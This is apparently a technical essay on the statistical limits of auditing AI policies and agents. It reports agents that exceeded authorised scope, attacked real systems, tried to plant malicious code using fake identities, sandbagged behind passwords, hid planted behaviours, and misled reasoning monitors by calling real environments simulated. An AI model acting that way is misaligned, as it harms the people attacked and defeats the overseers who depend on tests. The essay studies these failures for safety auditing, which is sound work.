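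Another option is to look for the state where a given action is most likely, without assuming anything about the distributions. This is the problem of finding the best of n bandit arms to within ε. Sampling every arm equally takes (2n/ε²) ln(n/δ) samples. Median Elimination, an older method, removes ln n from the formula, but *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer, 2020) points out that its constants are so large that equal sampling needs fewer samples for any n below 2¹⁵⁰⁰. The paper's own algorithms need about (2n/ε²) ln(1/δ) samples when n is very large, but use equal sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 arms. So none of these elimination methods would reduce the number of samples for the 20 to 10,000 candidates in the preprint's examples.

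Adaptive search also requires the auditor to return to the same state, but an auditor who only watches runs may see each state once. Jamieson and colleagues analyse this case for normally distributed observations. Suppose one observation in 64 comes from an altered state, and the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation, as with the smaller AntMaze deviation. Detection then takes on the order of 100,000 observations if the auditor knows the normal and altered distributions and how common alterations are, and on the order of 2.6 million if the auditor knows none of these. For an auditor who can return to any of 64 known states, M/β is 3,200.

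Even the figure of 2.6 million depends on all normal observations coming from the same distribution, but a real policy's normal action probabilities differ from state to state. Without a reference for each state, no number of samples can reveal a shift from 0.50 to 0.52, because 0.52 might be the normal probability in that state.

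## What lowers the cost of an audit

The auditor in the hidden-branch environment needs 921 exact queries because it has only a list of candidates and the policy's answers at single states. A trusted reference policy can shorten the list, access to the policy's internals can provide more information than those answers, and the developer can supply part of the audit's answer. All three have trade-offs. Values and losses in this section lie between 0 and 1.

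### A trusted reference policy

The lower bound for exact queries applies only if the audited class contains many near-optimal policies that behave differently. A supplier can remove most of them by changing the training objective. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy π₀, whose occupancy measure is d₀:

score(π) = V(π) − λ × TV(d_π, d₀)

They assume that π₀ belongs to the audited class and is optimal. Its distance from itself is zero, so its score is V*, and no policy can score higher. Now take any policy π whose score is within α of the best:

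V(π) − λ × TV(d_π, d₀) ≥ V* − α

Rearranging gives

λ × TV(d_π, d₀) ≤ α − (V* − V(π)) ≤ α

because V(π) never exceeds V*. Every such policy therefore lies within α/λ of the reference. If λ is at least αH, this distance is at most 1/H, and one ball around d₀ covers them all. The capacity is then log₂ 1 = 0, and the auditor can answer the identity question by naming d₀, without any queries.

Shihab and colleagues checked this on the 252 shortest routes across the six-by-six grid. Their reference route goes right along the edge and then down, and α is 0.01. All the routes earn the same return, so a route stays in the set exactly when its distance from the reference is at most α/λ.

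| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 252 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

With H = 10, the theorem requires λ = 0.1. The capacity already reaches zero at λ = 0.05 because the two remaining routes fit in one ball.

A more common addition to a training objective is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices evenly over the actions. Every deterministic policy has zero entropy, so those with the same return still get the same score, and all 252 routes remain tied. Shihab and colleagues conclude that entropy alone is not enough, which is right if the class contains only deterministic policies. If it also contains policies that choose at random, the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the one that makes all 252 routes equally likely, but few robot owners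 would want that policy.

The price of the theorem is its assumption about π₀. Somebody must already have shown that the reference is optimal, which is what an audit of near-optimality is meant to establish, and which can take a number of queries proportional to |S||A|. The assumption can be weakened. If the reference falls short of V* by at most ε₀, the same steps give

TV(d_π, d₀) ≤ (α + ε₀)/λ

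so a penalty of (α + ε₀)H is enough to bring the capacity to zero. But a heavy penalty also protects the reference's faults.

In the warehouse example, suppose again that a parcel from the right aisle is really worth 1, and that the reference is the go-left controller. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the go-right controller scores 0.474 − 0.1 = 0.374, so training would keep the go-left controller, which scores 0.379. The capacity would still not be zero, because the two scores are within 0.01 of each other and the two controllers have nothing in common. Raising λ to 1.05 would bring the capacity to zero by ruling out the go-right controller, which is the better one.

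The auditor also has to check that the supplier's policy is close to the reference. If the auditor knows the environment, it can simulate runs of the deployed policy, as in the method for a list of candidates, and compare each answer with what the reference would do. About H² ln(1/δ) exact queries, or 30,000 for H = 100 and δ = 0.05, are enough to detect a policy more than 1/H from the reference. If no difference appears, the auditor can report d₀. If one does appear, the policy may still be within 1/H, so the auditor has to test further.

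This check doesn't use the reference's value, so an owner who is content with how an existing controller behaves can use the check to answer the identity question even if that controller isn't optimal. The check doesn't make the value question any easier to answer.

### What an internal probe adds

The sparse-signature theorem does not limit an auditor who can look inside the policy and learn about many states at once, so looking inside may reduce the number of queries an audit needs.

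Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a sample bound for this kind of access. The paper considers a model with a hidden internal switch that is rarely on for test inputs but often on for the inputs that the model meets after deployment. An auditor who sees only outputs on test inputs can easily miss it. The quantity to estimate is the risk R, the average loss on deployment inputs:

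R = p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

Here p is the share of deployment inputs that turn the switch on, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average losses with the switch on and off. A probe is a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether the switch is on. If it is right with probability s₁ when the switch is on and s₀ when it is off, its quality is g = s₀ + s₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. The theorem states that an auditor can estimate R to within e, with probability of error at most η, from

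m = 18 ln(12/η) / (g²e²)

deployment inputs and as many test inputs. For e = η = 0.05 and a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases, m is about 61,700. A perfect probe brings it down to 39,500.

However, an auditor who has deployment inputs can run the model on them and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 738 inputs and no probe. The formula with the probe gives a number at least 36 times higher, whatever the values of e, η and g. The advantage over an auditor with only test inputs therefore comes from the deployment inputs, not from the internals. Srivastava's definition of internal access allows the auditor to use both.

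The theorem's proof also makes a mistake when it corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors. The weights it uses leave out p, so the corrected losses are wrong on average. Suppose the switch is on for 10 per cent of deployment inputs, and the loss is 1 when it is on and 0 otherwise. The risk is then 0.1, but with the 90 per cent probe, the paper's estimate settles at about 0.012 if the auditor applies it to deployment inputs. More samples do not reduce this error. A correct adjustment is possible, but averaging the measured losses directly does not require one.

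A probe could reduce the number of outputs the auditor has to judge. Suppose a perfect probe that takes little compute shows that the switch is on for 10 per cent of deployment inputs, and the auditor knows that the model is harmless when the switch is off. To estimate R to within 0.01, the auditor then needs to estimate ℓ₁ only to within 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes 185 judged outputs, compared with 18,445 without the probe. But the probe is hard to trust, because measuring how often it detects the switch requires inputs that are known to turn the switch on, and the auditor is usually still looking for those.

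### Blind audits of planted behaviour

Researchers can test directly how much internal access helps by planting a behaviour in a model and having auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Nearly all of these experiments use language models rather than controllers, and they measure success rates, not query counts.

The largest comparison comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. The auditor, also a language model, questioned the target using one of 13 sets of tools and then named ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The auditor made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

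With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered those internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained more strongly not to confess.

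One case suggests how internals can help. Some models argued against AI regulation when a user brought up a particular law. With conversation alone, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable topics, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The autoencoder pointed to regulation, and the auditor then confirmed the behaviour by asking about it. In terms of the lower bounds, the internals reduced the number of candidates M, leaving fewer to test with ordinary queries. But the tool with varied prompts did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

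Another behaviour was closer to a trigger state, because the model gave only praise to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. None of the internal tools helped to find it. On two of the models, the auditor found it in nearly every run by using a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then generated users who worked at Anthropic. This method would not work on a robot controller, which outputs only actions.

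*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar ranking for models that kept a secret, such as a particular word. Tools that examine a model's internals consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the best methods used only inputs and outputs. The ranking may depend on the tools available at the time, since *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a newer internal tool that matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on two of the three tasks.

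Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five language models, two of which concealed their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by questioning the models and probing their internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly and mislabelled all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few worked examples, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. Training on a single example restored the full abilities of both dishonest models, but it sometimes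 improved the honest ones too.

The honest models matter because an auditor who accuses every model never misses a planted behaviour. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had something to find, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind AI auditor read answers from a model with nothing planted in it. When the answers replied to a direct question, the auditor concluded in only 8 per cent of cases that nothing was hidden. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time.

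Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight clean models to predict outcomes after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. An AI auditor that could only query the models found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test fixed in advance, although most of the failed reports pointed to something real but small. Giving the auditor the weights of two clean neural networks hardly improved its description of them. The R² rose from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match.

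These flaws were easier to find than the ones the lower bounds assume. In the cases where the model understated the risk of a group of patients, that group made up 6 to 13 per cent of the training patients, so an auditor who queried patients at random would need at most about 17 queries on average to meet one. Finding one altered state among a million would take a million queries on average. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how researchers trained the behaviour in, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours nobody planted.

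### Evidence from the developer

The developer usually knows more about the policy than the auditor does. In the hidden-branch environment, a developer can tell the auditor that the deployed policy departs from the routine on branch 7. The auditor makes one exact query there, and if the policy takes the distinguished action, only candidate 7 remains. That replaces 921 queries with one. The query rules out the other candidates only because every policy in the audited class departs on exactly one branch. If the policy might also depart on branches the developer has not mentioned, the auditor has to search the other 1,023.

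The value question needs different evidence, because the developer has to show that no alternative does much better. Computer scientists have studied the corresponding problem for classifiers. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources exchanges messages with a more powerful prover who may lie. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) applied the idea to learning, and *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The verifier wants a classification rule whose error is within ε of the lowest in a known class. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier with high probability (completeness), and even a prover with unlimited computing power must have only a low probability of getting the verifier to accept a much worse rule (soundness). To make this worthwhile, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*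 (2026) also requires that the verifier need fewer labelled examples than it would to learn the rule alone.

Take the class of 2⁴⁰ classifiers again, for which 6,283 labelled examples were enough to estimate every error rate to within 0.05. With a prover, the verifier can manage with 59 labels:

1. The verifier draws 6,283 inputs at random and obtains the correct labels for 59 of them. It sends all the inputs to the prover without labels.
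2. The prover returns a label for every input. The verifier rejects if any of the 59 labels it knows is wrong.
3. The prover names the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on this labelled list.
4. The prover convinces the verifier that no rule in the class makes fewer errors on the list. For this they use a general protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which lets a verifier check the result of a long computation with much less work than the computation itself. If the check succeeds, the verifier accepts the rule.

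The prover does not know which labels the verifier can check. If it mislabels more than 5 per cent of the inputs, the chance that its labels match all 59 the verifier knows is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. If it mislabels fewer, it changes each rule's error rate on the list by at most 0.05, so the true labels give the rule it names an error rate at most 0.1 above the best rule's. Each of these two rates may also be off by 0.05 because it is measured only on the list. The accepted rule's error rate is therefore within 0.2 of the best, and more labels and inputs would narrow this margin.

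The last two steps follow a protocol of Gur and colleagues in which the verifier labels the whole list. They also prove that the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class, however large, if the honest prover has unlimited computing time. They take this as a sign that the model becomes trivial unless the prover's computing time is limited, because the honest prover may have to search the entire class. Their main results are for particular classes where the honest prover can work efficiently. For example, if a rule depends on only k of the n input bits, the verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples, regardless of n.

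As of October 2026, a literature search finds no interactive proof of this kind for reinforcement-learning policies. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses neural networks as provers and verifiers to judge single inputs, not to show that a policy is near-optimal.

Translating the protocol for classifiers directly to policies would fail in the tree with one better leaf. Suppose an honest developer can convince the auditor that the delivered policy is optimal in the plain tree. A dishonest developer can send the same messages in a tree with one better leaf, so the auditor still needs the 990 billion tries to tell the two trees apart. The protocol works for classifiers because a few false labels barely change the error rate of any rule, whereas one false statement about a leaf can change the value of a policy by 0.5.

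If the auditor knows the rewards and transitions, the developer can send a certificate instead. This is a number U(s) for each state such that, for every state s and action a,

U(s) ≥ (1 − γ) × r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Applying the inequality at every step of a run shows that no policy can earn more than U at the starting state. For the warehouse, the developer could send 0.38 for the dock, 0.422 for the left aisle and 0.42 for the right. The auditor checks six inequalities and concludes that V* is at most 0.38, so the go-left controller, with its return of 0.379, is near-optimal. This saves computation but no environment queries, since an auditor with the same knowledge could have worked out V* alone. In an unknown environment, the auditor would have to test the inequalities by sampling. A false certificate may fail at only one state-action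 pair, so the auditor would have to sample all |S||A| of them.

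## What the bounds imply for auditing deployed agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading their output. When the agent is treated as a policy, the state is everything the model has received and written so far, and the action is the next token or tool call. Most of the auditing methods above need something that an auditor of these agents lacks, such as a list of candidate policies or a known environment. Values and losses in this section lie between 0 and 1.

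### A state that contains the whole history

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ histories of just 1,000 tokens. An auditor cannot query them all or list the ones that might trigger unusual behaviour. In long tasks, the agent will almost never meet the same history twice.

However, an auditor can query a chosen state more easily in a language model than in a robot. With direct access to the model, the auditor can write any history, including invented tool output, and sample the next action. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In one incident, the model stopped its attack after concluding in its written reasoning that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the outcome of the original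 run was not typical.

V* is usually unknown too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting any way to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not take over the network in any run. Those failures alone could not show whether the network was impossible to take over, which would make V* zero and Sol optimal, or whether Sol had fallen far short. More runs of Sol could not have settled the matter. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, which showed that Sol was far from optimal.

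### Which results carry over

A lower bound still applies if the real auditor has no more information than the auditor in the theorem and the policies that may have been deployed include the theorem's hard cases. The auditor in the hidden-branch environment knows the environment and has a list of candidates. An auditor who lacks both faces a worst case that is at least as hard. Upper bounds are less robust, because a method that relies on a list does not work without one.

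| Result | What it relies on | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating return from 738 runs | independent runs from a fixed distribution of tasks | still works if runs cannot affect one another |
| Certifying near-optimality by sampling every state-action pair | a manageable number of pairs | impractical |
| At least order M/b exact queries to identify a policy | M candidates more than 2/H apart | still a minimum, but M is at most of order bH² |
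| At least order M/β sampled queries to detect a deviation | M possible trigger states | still a minimum, but nobody can list the states |
| Identifying a policy in H² ln(M/δ) queries | a known environment and a list of candidates | unavailable |

The tests that come close to the M/β bound also need a reference for normal behaviour at each state. Without one, the auditor cannot tell whether an unusual reply is the normal reply to an unusual prompt.

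Estimating average return is the main auditing method that remains feasible under these bounds, but it does not help the auditor find a rare failure, because such a failure may hardly affect the average.

### Rare in tests, common in use

Srivastava's lower bounds concern a model with a hidden internal switch. When the switch is off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Let q be the share of test inputs that turn the switch on, p the share of deployment inputs that do, and L the difference between the average losses with the switch on and off. (Srivastava writes ε for q and δ for p.)

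An auditor who draws m test inputs at random meets at least one trigger with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger (q = 1/10,000), the auditor needs 10,000 inputs on average to find the first trigger, and 29,956 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the model misbehaves on only 30 per cent of triggers, the probability of failure on each input is 0.00003, and the auditor needs about 100,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

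Srivastava's passive bound limits how accurately an auditor with random test inputs can estimate the average loss in deployment. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one whose average loss in deployment is higher by pL. With probability (1 − q)ᵐ, none of the m inputs is a trigger, and the two models give the same outputs. Whatever figure the auditor then reports, its errors for the two models add up to at least pL. The expected error for at least one of the models is therefore no less than

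(pL/2)(1 − q)ᵐ

The published theorem is weaker by a factor of two:

expected error ≥ (pL/4)(1 − q)ᵐ

With q = 1/10,000, p = 0.1 and L = 1, the published bound after 1,000 tests is 0.023 and the sharper one is 0.045. An auditor who has seen no failures by then cannot tell whether the average loss in deployment is 0 or 0.1, and an estimate of 0.05 would be off by 0.05 in either case. After 30,000 tests, the published bound falls to 0.0012, because the auditor would probably have met a trigger.

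This rare deviation causes a large average loss only because p and q differ. If deployment inputs came from the same distribution as the tests, p would also be 1/10,000, and missing the switch would change the average loss by at most 0.0001. Srivastava's example of a gap is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip. Even without such a gap, a rare failure can matter to an owner who counts incidents. At a million runs a day, a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 happens about 100 times daily.

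An auditor who can bound the difference between test and deployment inputs can correct for it by running more tests. Suppose no kind of input is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in the tests. Then the failure rate in deployment, p, is at most 100 times the failure rate in the tests, q. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor must show that q is below 1 in a million, which takes about three million tests without a failure. The factor of 100 corresponds to the ratio of occupancies in an audit from logs, and it is just as hard to establish for inputs that nobody has thought of.

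### Choosing the test inputs

Srivastava's bound for adaptive auditors uses a trigger set that a random function selects, so that every new input has probability q of being a trigger, whatever the auditor has learned. After m queries, the expected error can still be as high as

(qL/4)(1 − mq)

With q = 1/10,000, L = 1 and m = 1,000, this bound is only 0.00002, about a thousandth of the passive bound. The formula contains q instead of p because, in this construction, deployment inputs have the same average probability q of being triggers as test inputs. An auditor who ran no tests and reported the safe model's loss would be off by only 0.0001 on average. The theorem shows that adaptive testing cannot reliably find randomly placed triggers, but not that missing them causes a large error in the estimated loss.

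An auditor's estimate of the loss can be far off if users know a secret that the auditor doesn't. If the model misbehaves on just one of N possible inputs, and its users know which one and send nothing else, the misbehaviour raises the average loss in deployment by L. An auditor who makes m queries finds that input with probability at most m/N. By the same argument as for the passive bound, the expected error can be at least (L/2)(1 − m/N). If the input is a hundred-character password, N is so large that this bound is about L/2 for any feasible m. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can hide unsafe behaviour from any auditor who has limited computing power and can only query it.

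The switch can also depend on whether the model is under test. Suppose the model misbehaves only when nothing in its history suggests a test, and every test leaves some sign of itself there. Then q is zero, and the passive bound stays at pL/4 however many tests of this kind the auditor runs. Making the tests more realistic would help.

Srivastava extends both bounds to switches that change the output only with some probability. The adaptive version of this extension cannot be right as stated, because the bound derived in its proof is zero when the output is certain to change, while the main theorem gives a positive bound for that case.

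### Failures that appeared within a few dozen runs

These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models contain such switches. In 2026, testers found serious failures in language-model agents with far fewer runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

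| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5's failure rate would be about 10 to 36 per cent. The 44 clean runs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the other five models had an average failure rate below 6.6 per cent in this test. They would show much less about each model separately, because nine clean runs, roughly the average per model, exclude only failure rates above 28 per cent.

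The runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left there. The outcome of a run could therefore depend on earlier runs, which undermines both the confidence interval and the use of Hoeffding's inequality. After each run, an auditor can restore independence by resetting everything the agent can reach, but this is impossible if the agent has access to the public internet.

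AISI later tested whether OpenAI's models would attack software projects outside the permitted scope of a simulated exercise. AISI's *Blog* reports more frequent attack activity by GPT-6 Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. At these rates, an auditor would need 9 runs of Astra or 47 of Sol for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one completed attack.

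Failures this common are easier to find than the ones the lower bounds describe, and finding them doesn't rule out rarer ones. An auditor who makes 122 runs has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

### One situation missing from the list

Anthropic's investigation shows how much a failure's frequency depends on the situations an auditor tests. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four already known, which involved seven runs.

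Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so an auditor drawing transcripts at random would need about 206 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven. In a simulation Anthropic built to recreate the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, so two runs would give a 96 per cent chance of seeing it.

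The two frequencies measure different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with the situation that led to the incidents, and the recreated exercise counted harmful actions in a simulation. But they do show that the difficulty lay in identifying the situation to test. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Once the testers knew about this situation, they needed very few samples. In terms of the M/β bound, the signal β was strong, but the M candidates had not included this situation.

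AISI reaches a similar conclusion from its simulations. Help Net Security reports that AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for designing tests, but said that how to spot failures not seen in earlier models is an urgent, open technical question.

Even which of two models appears safer can depend on the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concludes from its own evaluations that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tasks and instructions differed.

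A simulated test can also overstate the danger. When Anthropic repeated its recreated exercise with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems. Mythos 5 behaved much the same as signs that the environment was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

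### What an audit report can claim

An audit can estimate an agent's return. For example, the auditor can report that an agent completes 80 per cent of a stated set of tasks, give or take 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The report has to specify the model version, instructions, tools, any safeguards and the limit on computing time. AISI reports that raising this limit changes an agent's measured capability. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so the auditor has to check that runs counted as successes are genuine.

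The estimate applies only to the version tested. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and by early December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier figures are evidence about the newer model only if the auditor can bound how much the two models differ. Even if the average difference is small, the newer model could still fail on a few inputs that the earlier one handled correctly.

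An audit can also put an upper limit on how often a specified failure occurs under a specified distribution of inputs. If the failure occurs in none of m independent runs, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/m. A low limit therefore requires many runs, which is expensive when each run is long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The table uses $168 as the average cost of a run.

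| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | $1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5.0 million |

Auditors can run many more tests when tasks are shorter. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI documents its safety tests, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a test of that size found no failures of a given kind, the upper limit on their rate would be about 1 in 18,000 for similar tasks.

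The limit also depends on how reliably the auditor recognises a failure. If a monitor catches only half the failures, the auditor needs twice as many clean runs to support the same limit. Anthropic found that its new monitors of the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that its environment was simulated also misled them. Anthropic's first search for incidents had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident.

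The third kind of claim is a certificate relative to a stated class. For a trigger, the class could be a list of 1,000 suspicious phrases. The auditor can run the agent 59 times with each phrase, for a total of 59,000 runs. If no failure occurs, the auditor can certify that none of the phrases causes the failure more than 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a false certificate stays below 5 per cent however many phrases are tested, because any phrase that exceeds the limit would have to pass all 59 of its own runs.

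For the value question, the class could be ten named agents, including the delivered one. An auditor can certify that the delivered agent is within a stated margin of the best of the ten, with an uncertainty of 0.05, by estimating each agent's return to within 0.025. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 4,800 runs of each agent at 95 per cent confidence. Certifying near-optimality among all policies would still require an upper bound on V*, because a better strategy may exist that none of the ten agents uses, like the better leaf in the tree.

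An auditor cannot conclude that an agent has no hidden trigger, no matter how many clean runs it completes. At most, the auditor can say how common any trigger could be in the tested distribution, or which triggers the tests have excluded.

### What the auditor has to be able to see

A law or contract that only requires an independent audit does not specify which of these claims the auditor must establish. To be testable, the requirement would have to specify the failure, the distribution of inputs or the class of alternatives, the permitted error and the confidence level, and give the auditor enough access to support the claim. An auditor can establish a limit for test inputs it has chosen by querying the model, but a limit for actual use requires a sample of deployment inputs or evidence about how they differ from the tests.

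An audit also has to test the system its claim is about, so an auditor who wants the failure rate of the deployed product has to test the model and its filters together. AISI removed the developers' filters, which was appropriate for measuring what the models could do, but the resulting failure rates are for the models without filters. AISI notes that these configurations are not commercially available. Anthropic found that the cyber filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

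Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives METR broader access for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. METR can examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The additional transcripts can show how often similar situations arose, and employees may know of situations that the tests left out, so both could add candidates to the auditor's list. But METR's task is to investigate known incidents, so it can start from transcripts in which the failures occurred. An auditor looking for a failure that nobody has yet seen has no such transcript.
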